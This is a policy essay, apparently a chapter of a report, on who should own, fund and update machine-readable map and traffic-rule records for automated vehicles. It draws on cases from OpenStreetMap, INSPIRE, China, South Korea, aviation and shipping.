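### OpenStreetMap and Overture

OpenStreetMap began in Britain in 2004, when official map data was expensive. Anyone may use its data free if they credit it and keep any published database they build from it under the same open licence. Firms that want to combine it with their own data often dislike the second condition.

Volunteers map what interests them. Nagaraj and Stern show that OpenStreetMap is far ahead of Google in the Zaatari refugee camp in Jordan, where there is little advertising to sell. OpenStreetMap's quality is uneven elsewhere. They also describe a study by Nagaraj and Piezunka, which found that when Google Maps entered new countries, casual contributors to OpenStreetMap gave up while established volunteers did more. This is a risk for anyone who plans to rely on volunteers for speed limits, because the people most likely to report that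 a street in Bridgend has changed are casual contributors who live there.

The Overture Maps Foundation is an attempt by large companies to get the benefits of open mapping without the disorder. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded it in December 2022 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Members contribute money and engineers, merge OpenStreetMap with other sources, check the data and publish it free in regular releases. Stable identifiers allow different datasets to refer to the same building or road. TomTom, which used to live by licensing its own survey, now helps to give away a base map and charges for what it adds.

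A consortium like this reduces duplication better than any of the other arrangements, but its members have little reason to care about a lane in Powys. They can leave when their strategies change, and the consortium doesn't guarantee that any given entry is right, so nobody is responsible for its data in the way a council is responsible for a traffic order. Its road data comes largely from OpenStreetMap, so a Welsh speed limit missing there is likely to be missing in Overture too.

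### What happened when data became free, or expensive

The best-designed evidence on public maps comes from gold mining. Images from Landsat, the American satellite programme that began photographing the Earth in 1972, reveal the fault lines along which gold often lies. Clouds and technical failures meant that some regions got usable images years before others, for reasons unrelated to gold. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) used these delays to compare discoveries in mapped regions with those in regions not yet mapped. The later version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, reports that mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries and that the share made by small newcomers rose from about 10 to 25 per cent.

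Because the timing was close to random, this is good evidence that the images caused the discoveries. It measures the effect of having a cheap public map compared with having none, not the effect of cutting a price.

Landsat's own history offers evidence about the effect of price. The American government privatised the programme in 1984, and Nagaraj and Stern report that the price of a complete set of images of the mainland United States rose from about $250,000 in 1982 to over $1.9 million in 1991. General prices rose by about 40 per cent, so inflation explains little of the increase. While the images were expensive, scientists made fewer high-quality environmental maps of large areas, especially of developing countries, and tended to study smaller areas to save money. Other things also changed in those years, so this comparison is less clean than the one with clouds.

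Denmark has the best-known figures for addresses. A 2002 agreement made official address data free there. The Danish Enterprise and Construction Authority estimated in 2010 that this had brought direct benefits of about €62 million between 2005 and 2009, at a total cost of about €2 million. About 70 per cent of the benefit went to the private sector. A return of 31 to 1 deserves some suspicion, because the data became free across the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group, and because any fees that users saved were lost by the body that used to collect them. But the estimate also left out benefits to anyone who didn't get the data directly from the public distribution service or its distributors. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, it would be about three times the cost.

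Australia opened its national address file, with more than 13 million addresses and their coordinates, in February 2016. The publisher, a company owned jointly by the federal, state and territory governments, used to sell the file through resellers. It now publishes quarterly updates free under an agreement with the federal government and earns money from other products, such as data on buildings. This is useful evidence about how to pay for a free record, but weaker evidence about what the record is worth. The licence sensibly bars anyone from using the file to send mail without checking the addresses against a second source.

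Britain privatised its address file. Councils name streets and number houses, and Royal Mail adds postcodes and owns the resulting Postcode Address File of around 30 million addresses. The government sold the file along with the company in 2013, which a committee of MPs called a mistake the following year. The law requires the owner to maintain the file and make it available to anyone on reasonable terms, with oversight from a regulator, and by most accounts its quality is good. Users pay for licences, and Royal Mail's rights in the file have also hindered an alternative. In 2014 and 2015 the Open Data Institute backed an attempt to build an open address file, which stopped partly because nobody could be sure that addresses gathered elsewhere didn't derive from Royal Mail's. The 2016 budget set aside £5 million towards an open register, but none followed. Since 2025 the file has belonged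 to the group of the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský, who bought Royal Mail's parent company.

None of these cases concerns vehicles that act on the data within a second, but together they make it likely that even a fair price keeps out small and new users first, and a government can't easily consult users who don't exist yet.

### Raising ten million a year

Funding a record through subscriptions can exclude users who would cost almost nothing to serve. Suppose a record of traffic rules costs 10 million a year to keep, and 1,000 subscribers cover this by paying 10,000 each. Another 500 small firms would use the record if it cost them 6,000 a year or less. The price keeps them out, and together they lose 3 million a year in value.

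Cutting the price for everyone to 6,000 brings in 1,500 subscribers and 9 million, a shortfall of 1 million. Charging large firms 10,000 and small ones 6,000 would raise 13 million and exclude nobody, if the owner could tell them apart. In practice, large firms would find ways to look small, and the owner would have to spend some of the money on auditing its customers.

Tax funding lets everybody use the record, but taxes discourage some work and investment. If each 1 million raised causes 200,000 in such losses, funding the record from taxes costs the economy an extra 2 million a year, against 3 million gained from the small firms. If the losses are 300,000 per million, the gain disappears. The case for tax funding therefore depends on how many users a price would exclude. The gold study suggests that the excluded group includes newcomers whom no survey of present demand would count.

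A levy on operators charges those who benefit from the records. With 50,000 automated vehicles on the road, 200 a year each would cover the 10 million, a small sum compared with the cost of such a vehicle. With 500 vehicles, the levy would be 20,000 each, a heavy burden on the first operators. European airlines already pay a similar charge to Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body for air traffic. It bills each flight by distance and by the square root of the aircraft's weight, so an aircraft four times as heavy pays twice as much for the same distance. The money covers aeronautical information as well as air traffic control. This works because every flight files a plan. A levy on vehicles would miss an AI agent that plans care workers' rounds, because the agent has no equivalent of a vehicle registration.

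The custodian can keep the record free and sell a premium service. Suppose 200 large firms pay 15,000 each for guaranteed response times and telephone access to an engineer. That raises 3 million and leaves 7 million to find. The danger is that the custodian could start to earn more when the free version gets worse. Ordnance Survey, Britain's state-owned mapping company, has given away its simpler maps since 2010 and sold the detailed ones, which are the ones a machine would want. It would be safer to give everyone the same data at the same time and sell only the service around it.

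| Way to pay | Who pays the 10 million | Who is kept out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at 10,000 | 1,000 subscribers | 500 small firms | 3 million of lost use a year |
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Nobody | 2 million a year, if each million raised does 200,000 of damage |
| Levy per vehicle | Operators: 200 each for 50,000 vehicles | Early operators, when fleets are small | Misses users without vehicles |
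| Free record, paid premium service | 3 million from 200 large firms, the rest from taxes | Nobody | 1.4 million a year on the same assumption, and a temptation to neglect the free version |

It seems best to fund a new record of rules from taxes at first, then add a levy per vehicle or per kilometre once fleets are large enough to keep the levy small. A flat fee per company would be worse than either, because a start-up with ten vans would pay as much as Waymo.

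### Private owners and public owners

People who favour private ownership can compare what the British government and Waymo have done since 2018. The government published its study of digital traffic orders that year, and sending the data is still voluntary. Waymo opened its first paid taxi service that December and has since mapped and opened one American city after another. A company whose product stops working when the map is wrong has a reason to work quickly, and it can raise hundreds of millions without waiting for a government budget. A car maker with a contract can also sue a map supplier for damages and collect from its assets and insurance, whereas governments tend to publish data under notices that disclaim its legal force, as the American and European law databases do.

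Much of this is true of lane maps but not of rules. Waymo can survey a kerb whenever it likes, without waiting for 200 councils to change how they work. Several companies have tried to collect traffic orders by hand, and none did it quickly. Private investment can also fund duplicate work, as it did with the four American street surveys, and Japan's private company needed public money. The liability argument has some force, because the threat of damages makes a supplier more careful, but a contract protects the car maker and does nothing for the pedestrian. Parliament could also make a public custodian liable by statute.

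The case for public ownership rests on continuity, neutrality and access. A country will need a record of its speed limits for as long as it has speed limits, and no company can promise to last that long. Britain's address file has changed hands twice in twelve years, and its users had no say either time. Private owners may compete with their customers, as the owners of HERE and Dynamic Map Platform do. A public owner can give everyone access because it doesn't have to recover the cost from users.

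Continuity is the least convincing of these arguments, since governments withdraw funding too. A statutory duty to maintain the British address file has kept it going through two changes of owner, and a legislature can impose such a duty on anyone. States aren't always neutral, either. Korea long refused to let detailed map data leave the country, and it did not confirm until November 2026 that Google had met the security conditions for exporting it (박, 2026, *정부, 구글 지도 반출 조건 이행 확인…국외 이전 수순*).

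Access is the strongest argument for public ownership. The usual objection is that free data is a gift to Google, which could afford to pay. That is true, but unlike Google, start-ups couldn't manage without it. In the gold study, newcomers more than doubled their share. The objection does show that access depends on the licence and the price, and a state can buy an open licence from a private mapmaker without owning the mapping operation.

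### Matching the owner to the record

These arguments lead to different conclusions for different records, so a sponsor should ask four questions about each one and not expect a single owner for all of them.

1. **Does a public body create the fact?** A council knows its own speed limit before anyone else can, and a survey can only catch up. Such records should stay in public ownership and be free to use. Speed limits, planned closures, addresses and vehicle authorisations all belong here, which means that Britain sold its address file to the wrong kind of owner.
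2. **Would two versions on the same street do harm?** Two taxis with different speed limits for one road are a danger to each other. Two taxis with slightly different lane maps are not, because each checks its map against what it sees. Where rival versions are harmless, competition between private owners is worth having.
3. **Would anybody make the record, everywhere it is needed, without public money?** Companies will map the lanes of San Francisco. They probably won't map those of mid Wales. There the government should pay for the survey and insist on an open licence, whoever does the work.
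4. **If one supplier wins, can users leave?** If they can't, the law should oblige the supplier to maintain the record and license it on reasonable terms, as it does with the British address file, and should let a regulator settle disputes about price.

Korea's road map met the test in the third question in 2016, when local firms couldn't afford to make one. A government deciding today should first find out whether its car makers still want a lane-level map, since many developers' cars now drive without one, and if they do, whether they would share the cost as the Japanese founders did. The simple road network that rule records need is a safer purchase, whether or not cars turn out to need lane-level maps.

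Planned and unplanned road closures have to be treated separately. A council decides when to close a road for resurfacing, so it should own the record of that closure. When an overturned lorry blocks a road, a firm receiving data from thousands of phones there will usually know before the council does. Governments would do better to buy or swap data for that information than to build their own detection network. They should keep responsibility for what only they can supply, such as confirmation that the road has officially reopened.

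## Combining the records of many agencies and countries

If each record has the owner that suits it, one journey can depend on records from many owners. A lorry driving about 50 km from Aachen in Germany to Liège in Belgium uses roads maintained by a German city, a German federal company and the Belgian region of Wallonia, each of which keeps its own data on bridges and closures. The software that plans the trip needs one answer for the whole route.

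### One database or many custodians

In a central design, every custodian sends a copy of its data to one database, whose operator converts the copies to a single format as they arrive. The planning software needs only one query to get, for example, every height limit along the route. But the reply is only as current as the custodians' last deliveries, and a fault in the database cuts off every user at once.

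In a federated design, the custodians keep the data and agree on standards for describing and delivering them. The same request then takes five steps.

1. The software asks a catalogue who holds height limits for the area. The catalogue contains only metadata, meaning descriptions of datasets and where to find them.
2. The catalogue returns the addresses of three services.
3. The software sends its request to all three.
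4. Each custodian's server replies from its own current data.
5. The software merges the replies into one list.

The last step, combining the records, is the hard one. Suppose one custodian records the height limit on a bridge's sign and another records the measured gap under the bridge. Both files contain the value 4.0. For a lorry 3.95 metres high, the first value means it is allowed through, while the second means it has only five centimetres to spare. Two neighbouring countries' surveys may also place the same road two metres apart at the border, so the software finds no connection and sends the lorry another way.

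A common standard reduces the number of converters needed to combine records. If 27 countries publish in their own formats and 20 map makers want the data, the map makers need 540 converters (27 × 20). With a common format, 47 are enough, one for each country and one for each map maker. But the countries must pay for 27 of these, while most of the savings go to the map makers.

Federated services also fail more often when a query needs all of them. If each works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, three are all available 97 per cent of the time, but 27 are all available only 76 per cent of the time. A moving vehicle can't depend on such low availability, so working systems usually combine federated and central designs. In England, councils remain responsible for their traffic orders while a central service distributes copies. In shipping, national hydrographic offices make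 electronic charts to a common standard, and regional centres in Norway and Britain check and distribute many of them. Local custody with a central point of access looks like the best arrangement for rule records too, provided that each copy shows when it left the custodian.

### INSPIRE, Europe's federation

The European Union has tried the federated design on a large scale. Its INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set up a spatial data infrastructure for environmental policy, with 34 themes that include transport networks and addresses. It required public authorities to describe their datasets with metadata, convert them to common data models, share them with one another, and run online services for finding, viewing and downloading them. Governments had to report on progress, and the European Commission had to run a portal for the whole Union. The directive did not require anyone to collect new data.

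Before the INSPIRE Directive took effect, Europe's authorities had documented little of the data they held. The Commission's 2016 progress report, available on EU Monitor, refers to 1,384 datasets identified in 2007. It describes conformity between 2010 and 2013 as low, and conversion to the common models, due by 2020, as the most challenging task.

The Commission evaluated the directive again in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the evaluation found that INSPIRE had made data sharing normal, opened up public data and built expertise. It also found that converting data to common models was the most costly part, that the rules were too detailed and tied to particular technologies, and that few people used some of the services.

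In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing most of the technical rules, including the duties on common models, online services, data sharing and reporting. The INSPIRE portal would also close, and Europe's general open data portal would take over its search function. The metadata duties would stay. To replace the deleted rules, the proposal relies on the 2019 Open Data Directive and a 2023 regulation on "high-value" datasets, which covers 33 of the 34 INSPIRE datasets.

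The Commission expects savings of 24 to 64 per cent of a yearly cost of about €26.5 million, or about €6.4 million to €17 million a year. But its estimate of that cost ranges from €5 million to €49 million, and at the bottom of that range the savings would be only €1.2 million to €3.2 million a year. Even €26.5 million is about €1 million per member state, which is little for a continental infrastructure, though it leaves out what governments spent on conversion in earlier years.

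The important change for machines is that the Commission would drop INSPIRE's article on keeping data coherent where a feature, such as a road, crosses a border, because it says the article is no longer needed once the rules on common models go. The Open Data Directive lets authorities publish in any format they already have, and asks for open formats and standards where possible. Each map maker would then have to join the Aachen road to the Belgian one itself, which would bring back some of the 540 converters.

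In the Commission's consultation, 175 of 227 respondents supported putting INSPIRE under the EU's general data rules, and 22 opposed it. Many also asked the Commission to protect geospatial expertise and interoperability standards, and several wanted a European platform built on national nodes. wetransform's *European Spatial Data Infrastructures* describes the proposal as only "loosely based" on earlier recommendations, which included keeping shared code lists. The firm earns money by converting such data, but its point about code lists is sound, because they keep programs from confusing a sign with a bridge.

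The Parliament and the governments must agree to the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements for spatial information infrastructure in the Union* (2025). The European Commission's *INSPIRE Proposal* (2026), a presentation to governments in January, lists Austria, France, Sweden and Belgium as having raised questions about the common models. Cutting the reporting and the prescribed technology would be sensible, as would keeping the code lists and the frontier rule at least for transport and addresses.

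### The American Geospatial Data Act

The United States began by coordinating federal agencies through a committee formed in 1990 under White House guidance. In 2015, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that agencies still bought and collected overlapping data and could not say how much they spent. It used addresses as an example. The Census Bureau has a nearly complete list of American addresses, but the law that keeps census answers confidential also prevents it from sharing that list. The Postal Service has its own restrictions.

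The Geospatial Data Act of 2018 wrote the Federal Geographic Data Committee into law, with the Secretary of the Interior as chair. The committee must set standards, and each data theme must have a lead agency that coordinates it and plans its development. The Department of Transportation leads on transport, the Census Bureau on state and county boundaries, and the Bureau of Land Management on federal land records.

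Unlike INSPIRE, the Act also has a sanction for agencies within the government. Five years after the committee sets the standards for a theme, agencies may not spend federal money on data that don't meet them unless they obtain a waiver. Inspectors general, the auditors inside each department, must regularly check compliance.

When the first audits came due in 2020, the committee had not yet established the standards, so the inspectors could not test the data against them. They instead checked whether agencies had carried out their general duties, such as writing a strategy and assigning responsibilities, and found uneven progress. These audits are poor evidence about the data, because an agency can have a strategy and still record roads in the wrong place. The countdown to the spending ban starts only when the standards are established, so each late standard also delayed the ban.

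### Late, unused and unfunded

Both systems were late because the body that had to convert the files or set the standards gained little from doing so, and nobody else could do it. A Belgian road authority, for example, already understands its own files, so converting them to a European model mainly helps people in other countries.

Some authorities converted their data but found few users. Britain applied INSPIRE while it was in the EU, and the government later asked the Open Data Institute to review the results. The institute found positive changes across the public sector, but the policymakers who were supposed to use the data had little part in designing the system, so the benefits fell short even where the technical work was good. Usefulness was also harder to measure than compliance with the standard. A record for automated vehicles has an advantage because its users are a few dozen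 companies that the custodian can meet with. The custodian should publish one region first, see which fields the developers load, and only then make the format compulsory.

Local authorities had the least money. The 2022 evaluation found that national governments paid most of INSPIRE's costs, but the Commission still learned from talks with national experts that some data providers were short of staff and tired of overlapping duties. The gap between local work and funding is wider in the United States, where counties and cities assign most addresses but the 2018 Act binds only federal agencies and gave counties no money. The Department of Transportation therefore relies on state and local governments to volunteer data for its National Address Database, which is missing addresses where they don't. England's £37,000 for each highway authority is a small sum, but it goes to the staff who enter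 the orders.

### China's licences for cars that map

Better standards don't help where the law stops data from leaving the country. China told UN-GGIM that since 2016 it has treated maps for automated driving as a kind of electronic navigation map, which only licensed firms may make. In 2022 it clarified that car makers and software developers must get a licence or hire a licensed firm, according to Euronews (2022).

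Foreign companies cannot get the licence, even through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, according to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations*. Map data must stay in China unless the natural resources ministry approves their transfer abroad, which probably also requires a separate security assessment.

In July 2024 the ministry spelled out how this applies to cars. According to Duan, Wang and Zuo, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, it considers a connected vehicle to be surveying when it collects camera images, laser scans or even the layout of road connections, so a car that drives without an HD map is still surveying. Data that a car gathers for navigation or map-making must go straight to the licensed firm, and nobody else may see them. The lawyers think the ministry was targeting companies that had hired a licensed partner in name only.

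The government's reason is military. Liu, Zhao and colleagues explain that raw survey data can contain the exact positions of bases. In October 2024 the Ministry of State Security said that a foreign company had used a licensed Chinese firm to collect map data containing state secrets, under cover of research into automated driving. The ministry named neither company, so outsiders can't check the story. The general worry is reasonable, though. If 100,000 cars with precise positioning passed a naval base every week, they would record each new gate and radar mast, which is far more than one tourist with a phone could learn.

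The rule hurts map accuracy as well as foreign firms. When a car maker's cars detect a moved stop line, the company cannot look at the data and has to rely on its partner to correct the map. New entries also need a security review, and cars go on using the old ones until it is finished. Since 2022 Shanghai has tested ways to update maps from ordinary cars and to speed up reviews, according to the city's trial guidelines of August 2025. But the city has not loosened the basic rule, and its new surveying regulation, in force since 1 October 2026, applies it to drones as well as cars.

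### Google and South Korea's detailed map

South Korea's dispute with Google over map exports lasted 19 years. The country has a national map at a scale of 1:5,000, on which one centimetre represents 50 metres, and sending any map more detailed than 1:25,000 abroad requires ministerial approval (Digital Today). Google asked to export the map in 2007 and 2016, and the government refused both times because it could expose military sites. South Korea is still formally at war with the North. Without the export, Google could not offer driving or walking directions there.

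Google applied again in February 2025. After three postponements, a body of seven ministries and outside advisers agreed on 27 February 2026, the first time that a foreign company had won such access (The Korea Times' *Korea conditionally approves Google request to export map data* (2026)). Its main conditions were these:

- A Korean partner processes the raw data on servers in Korea, and the government reviews the result before it leaves.
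- Only the base map and transport networks may go, without contour lines, and Google may use them only for navigation and directions.
- Google removes the coordinates of Korean territory from its worldwide services and obscures sensitive sites in its imagery, including old images.
- Google keeps a responsible officer in Korea and provides a "red button" for security emergencies.

South Korea's government can suspend or revoke Google's permit for the country's high-precision map data. On 13 November 2026 it announced that Google had removed Korean coordinates from its maps (The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026)). Google had also built a control system just for Korea, which blocks any app update that might expose the coordinates again (The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026)).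 Google reportedly chose the navigation firm TMAP Mobility to process the map data, and could start using the data in 2027.

Yoo Ki-yoon, a former head of the national mapping agency, argued in The Star's *Why you can’t use Google Maps in S. Korea* (2026) that the real issue in the dispute was tax, not security. By early February Google had accepted nearly every security condition and refused only to build a data centre, which he thought would have exposed its Korean earnings to the tax office. The government dropped that demand three weeks later, under the threat of American tariffs. The Investor's *Approval mandates removal of coordinates and domestic processing, easing US tariff tension* attributes the timing to trade pressure, not to a change in the security debate.

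Estimates of the economic effect are useless for deciding whether to allow the export. The Star's *Map data exports US$136bil risk for South Korea* (2026) reports a study that put the losses from export without strong safeguards at up to 197 trillion won over ten years. Another paper put the gains at 18 trillion won over five years, and the mapping agency had estimated in 2021 that tourism would add 4.1 trillion won (Bizhankook). Yoo said none of the recent studies was "remotely credible", because nobody can separate the effect of a map from that of the advertising, shopping and taxi services around it.

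Korean firms had a fairer complaint. Taxpayers spent 670 billion won on the map over about 30 years and pay 30 billion a year to update it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Junho Jung Urges Caution on Overseas Transfer of High-Precision Maps*. Google now gets it without paying tax on the scale of its domestic rivals. That is an argument for taxing Google properly. Yoo replied that any such tax would hit every foreign technology company and provoke Washington, which shows why the government used the map as leverage. But doing so kept the map from every foreign newcomer, however small, and The Asia Business Daily's *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure* reports that Apple's application is still pending.

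The final conditions suggest that the government could have protected its bases without refusing outright. In 2016 it asked Google to blur them in its satellite images, and Google declined. Ten years later, the two sides agreed to much the same thing. A country in Korea's position should sort the layers of its map by how much harm their release could do. An enemy could learn little from speed limits, closures and a simple road network that he couldn't learn by driving around, and these are the layers foreign vehicles need most. Precise positions and images of sensitive sites can stay in the country.

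### Two official names for one gulf

Sometimes every custodian publishes its record, but the records contradict each other. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to remove the old name from the federal names database. Google, whose policy is to follow official government sources, changed its maps in February. It showed the new name to users in the United States, the old name to users in Mexico, and the old name with the new one in brackets to everyone else. Apple and Microsoft also adopted the new name.

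Mexico sued Google, arguing that the US order renaming the Gulf of Mexico covered only the part above the US continental shelf, whereas Google's label covered the whole gulf. The order does describe that smaller area, so Google had copied the new name correctly but applied it to too large an area.

Google already showed borders differently depending on the user's location. In India its maps have shown all of Kashmir inside the country, as Indian law demands, while users elsewhere have seen dotted lines. This keeps a company out of court and does little harm to people reading the map. It works badly for software, though, because an AI agent booking freight for a Mexican shipper may get the American version of a map if its server is in Virginia.

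Errors about borders can be more serious than errors about names. In 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied land on the San Juan river that Costa Rica claimed, and their commander cited Google Maps in his defence. Google found that its border was off by up to 2.7 km because of an error in US State Department data. The International Court of Justice awarded the land to Costa Rica in 2015. Google Maps was hardly the cause of the dispute, but a drone that relied on the same map would have crossed the border with no commander to hold responsible.

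A machine-readable record can avoid choosing a winner by storing each claim separately and attaching all of them to one permanent identifier.

| Claimant | Name | Area covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gulf of America | US continental shelf, up to the Mexican and Cuban boundaries | Presidential order, 2025 |
| Mexico | Golfo de México | The whole gulf | Established official usage |
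| International Hydrographic Organization | Gulf of Mexico | The whole gulf | List of sea limits, 1953 |

A program that uses the identifier keeps working when a government changes the name, while one that searched the American database for "Gulf of Mexico" would have stopped finding the gulf. Some open datasets already work roughly like this. Natural Earth, a free world map, has versions that show borders as different countries see them, and Overture's format can list which countries accept or dispute a boundary.

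Border records also need a field for the authority that controls the ground in practice. A delivery company wants to know whose police will stop its van, regardless of who has the better legal claim. A drone near a disputed border should treat both sides' restrictions as binding, just as a car should follow the lower of two conflicting speed limits. Ships have had problems without such a rule. Two countries' electronic charts can overlap in disputed waters, and a ship's display may show either one. In 2018 the International Hydrographic Organization resolved that its members should remove overlaps that endanger ships.

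National agencies often can't maintain a record of competing territorial claims. China approves every map before publication, and an Indian publisher that prints a border different from the official one risks prosecution, so neither country's agency could list a rival's claim beside its own. Each agency can still publish its own claim, with its extent and date, and leave an international body or a republisher outside both countries to combine the claims in one table.

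## Keeping entries current and correcting errors

Wales gave mapmakers fourteen months' notice of its new speed limit, but some cars still had the old one twenty months after it took effect. A government that wants to avoid such delays has to decide who must report a change, how soon, how often the custodian publishes, and what happens to anyone who reports late. Publishing more often is the easiest of these to arrange, since it mostly takes software, but it often helps the least.

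### How many entries are out of date

When the facts behind an entry change, there is a reporting delay before the custodian learns of it. Users then have to wait for the next edition to get the correction.

Call the reporting delay d, the time between editions T, and the average number of times an entry changes in a year λ. A user who consults the record some time s after the latest edition sees the world as it was d + s ago. If changes come at random, the chance that the entry has not changed since then is e^(−λ(d+s)). Users look at every point in the cycle, so s can be anything from 0 to T. Averaging over s gives the share of entries that are stale:

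1 − e^(−λd) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Speed limits might change once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), with a new edition of the record every 28 days. If the custodian learns of each change immediately, about 0.8 per cent of the entries are stale. If the custodian learns of each change 90 days late, about 5.5 per cent are stale.

| Reporting delay | Edition every 6 months | Edition every 28 days | Edition every day |
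|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 7 days | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 90 days | 9.4% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

Suppose a custodian of 100,000 speed limits publishes updates every 28 days, councils take 90 days to report changes, and the custodian has money for one improvement. Daily publishing would fix about 700 of its 5,500 stale entries, while getting councils to report within a week would fix about 4,400. The custodian can't publish changes it hasn't been told about, so at least 4.8 per cent of entries will be stale, however often it publishes, as long as the reporting delay stays at 90 days.

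Each republisher adds a delay. If a council reports changes within 30 days, a national service publishes weekly, a mapmaker issues a new map each quarter and the car updates twice a year, about 9 per cent of the speed limits stored in the car are out of date. The car's update schedule, which no public custodian controls, accounts for more than half of that.

The formula assumes that changes are scattered through the year, so it works poorly for a week like the one in September 2023, when most of the 30 mph streets in Wales changed overnight. It also leaves out entries that were wrong from the start. Its results are very different for records of conditions. A motorway lane that crews close every night and reopen every morning changes twice a day. To keep its entry wrong for less than 2 per cent of the time, the custodian must learn of each change within about ten minutes and publish every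 five.

Planned changes are easier to handle than unplanned ones because the custodian can learn of them before they take effect. If it learns of a new speed limit in January and publishes it with a start date of 1 March, a car that downloads the file in February will not have a stale entry when the limit changes.

### Making the change wait for the record

Aviation schedules almost all permanent changes in advance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that makes the rules, has set a worldwide calendar of dates, 28 days apart, on which changes to routes, radio frequencies and landing procedures take effect. One date was 26 November 2026 and the next is 24 December. National authorities should issue a change at least 42 days before its date, so that it reaches users at least 28 days before. ICAO recommends 56 days for major changes. Database firms use the interval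 to convert the change for aircraft computers, which typically hold both the current edition and the next. After the date, the authority should leave the entry unchanged for another 28 days unless the change was temporary.

The 28-day cycle works because the authority delays each change until users have the updated data. If changes took effect immediately and were published only in the next 28-day update, every pilot would have old data for an average of two weeks after each change.

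Urgent changes, such as a closed runway or a broken light, go out as separate notices called NOTAMs. They are fast, but there are too many of them. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet almost landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. One of the airport's two parallel runways had closed for the night, and the pilots mistook the taxiway for the runway that was still open. The closure was on page 8 of their 27-page briefing, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Software would read all 27 pages, so volume matters less to it. But many notices are written in abbreviated free text, which software can misread, so it needs the runway, the times and the status in separate fields.

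Councils could copy the main idea for speed limits, one-way streets and weight limits, because they choose the start date themselves. A national law could say that no such order takes effect until 28 days after its digital version appears in the record. This would give road authorities a stronger reason to report than the reporting deadline Korea has to rely on, since a council that forgot to send the data could not enforce its order. Drivers near a dangerous junction would wait an extra month for a lower limit, so the law would need an exception for urgent safety orders, which councils would probably apply too broadly.

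### Ships have to report dangers and carry current charts

Wrecks happen without warning, so hydrographic offices such as Britain's issue chart corrections every week, in Notices to Mariners, and send urgent warnings by radio. Under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, governments must collect hydrographic data and keep their charts up to date. A ship's master who meets a direct danger to navigation must tell nearby ships and the authorities by every means available. Ships must also carry up-to-date charts, and port inspectors can detain those that don't.

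Two features of the nautical chart system are worth copying on land. First, the penalty also applies to users, who on the roads have so far had little reason to update their maps promptly. Second, corrections are numbered so that a navigator or a program can tell at once if one is missing, a warning that a car using a speed-limit map from an old SD card doesn't get. Each printed notice gives the number of the previous correction to the same chart, and electronic chart updates are numbered in sequence.

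### Europe's speed assistance and traffic data rules

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the limit and either warns against exceeding it or holds the car back. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. A system may find the limit from road signs, infrastructure signals, map data, or a mixture. It must recognise an ordinary numerical sign within two seconds of passing it. When it can't determine the limit, it must notify the driver, and if it shows a guess, it must put a question mark beside the number. The question mark is a good model for any machine-readable record because it lets the driver distinguish a guess from a known limit.

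According to TomTom's *Why quality of digital maps matters for Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) compliance*, an ISA system must be correct for over 90 per cent of the distance on a 300 to 400 km test drive to be approved. On a 350 km drive, it can therefore be wrong for almost 35 km. This may be good enough for a warning that the driver can ignore, but not for a vehicle that drives itself.

The test drive takes place when the type of car is new. Suppose a system relied on its map alone, the map was perfect on the day of sale, and each speed limit changed on average once in 20 years. Without updates, about 10 per cent of the limits would be wrong after two years. Inspectors could catch such a car because the regulation requires that they can easily verify the version of its map data, but the check doesn't update the map. A roadworthiness test that failed cars with maps more than a year old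 would give drivers a reason to update them, as port inspections do for shipowners, provided that the car maker had to supply the update free.

A second EU law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022), requires each country to run a single access point where mapmakers and others can find traffic data. It covers nearly all public roads open to motor traffic and sets earlier deadlines for closures, traffic rules and restrictions than for other data. Its preamble only encourages mapmakers to take in updates "in a timely manner" and work with public authorities to correct inaccuracies.

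The preamble also states that nobody has to start collecting data or digitise data that exist only on paper. An authority that has built a database of its speed limits must therefore share and update it, while one that keeps them on paper has no such duty, which oddly puts the heavier burden on the more modern authority. A 2023 amendment to the parent directive partly fixes this by listing kinds of data that countries must have in digital form by fixed dates, mainly for the larger roads. Enforcement is light, since countries may check compliance using the authorities' and companies' own declarations, as long as these include evidence.

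TN-ITS, a European exchange format, lets road authorities send mapmakers only what has changed, such as a new speed limit or access restriction, so mapmakers needn't download a whole country's data and look for differences. ERTICO (2026), the partnership of companies and public bodies that runs the TN-ITS platform, supports its case with a demonstration in Maastricht, where an automated car drove on public roads with little help but mistook a cycle lane for a general traffic lane. It then failed to find the entrance to a car park, and the driver took over.

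This is weak evidence for TN-ITS because the entrance was the greater problem, and ERTICO assigns that to a different project, on parking data. A camera should also have been able to recognise a cycle lane. The arithmetic above is a better argument for sending only changes, because small files make it easy for an authority to report a change on the day it makes it.

### Work zones in the United States

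The United States has a common format for roadworks data, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the federal transport department developed with states and companies. It records each work zone's location, start and end times, and affected lanes. The most useful fields record whether somebody has verified the times and positions. Contractors often start late, so a feed built only from permits will show a lane as closed while traffic is still using it. Each feed gives its refresh interval, so users can tell when it has stopped working. States choose whether to publish a feed.

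| Regime | Who reports | When users get the change | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National authorities | At least 28 days before it takes effect, or by urgent notice | The change should wait for a later date |
| Shipping | Governments and ships' masters | Weekly, or by radio for dangers | Inspectors can detain a ship whose charts are old |
| EU traffic data rules | Authorities and firms that already hold digital data | Depends on the kind of data | Each country checks, partly from the holders' own declarations |
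| TN-ITS | Authorities that take part | Whenever the authority sends changes | No penalty in the exchange itself |
| US work zone format | States and other road operators that take part | At the interval the feed gives | No penalty |

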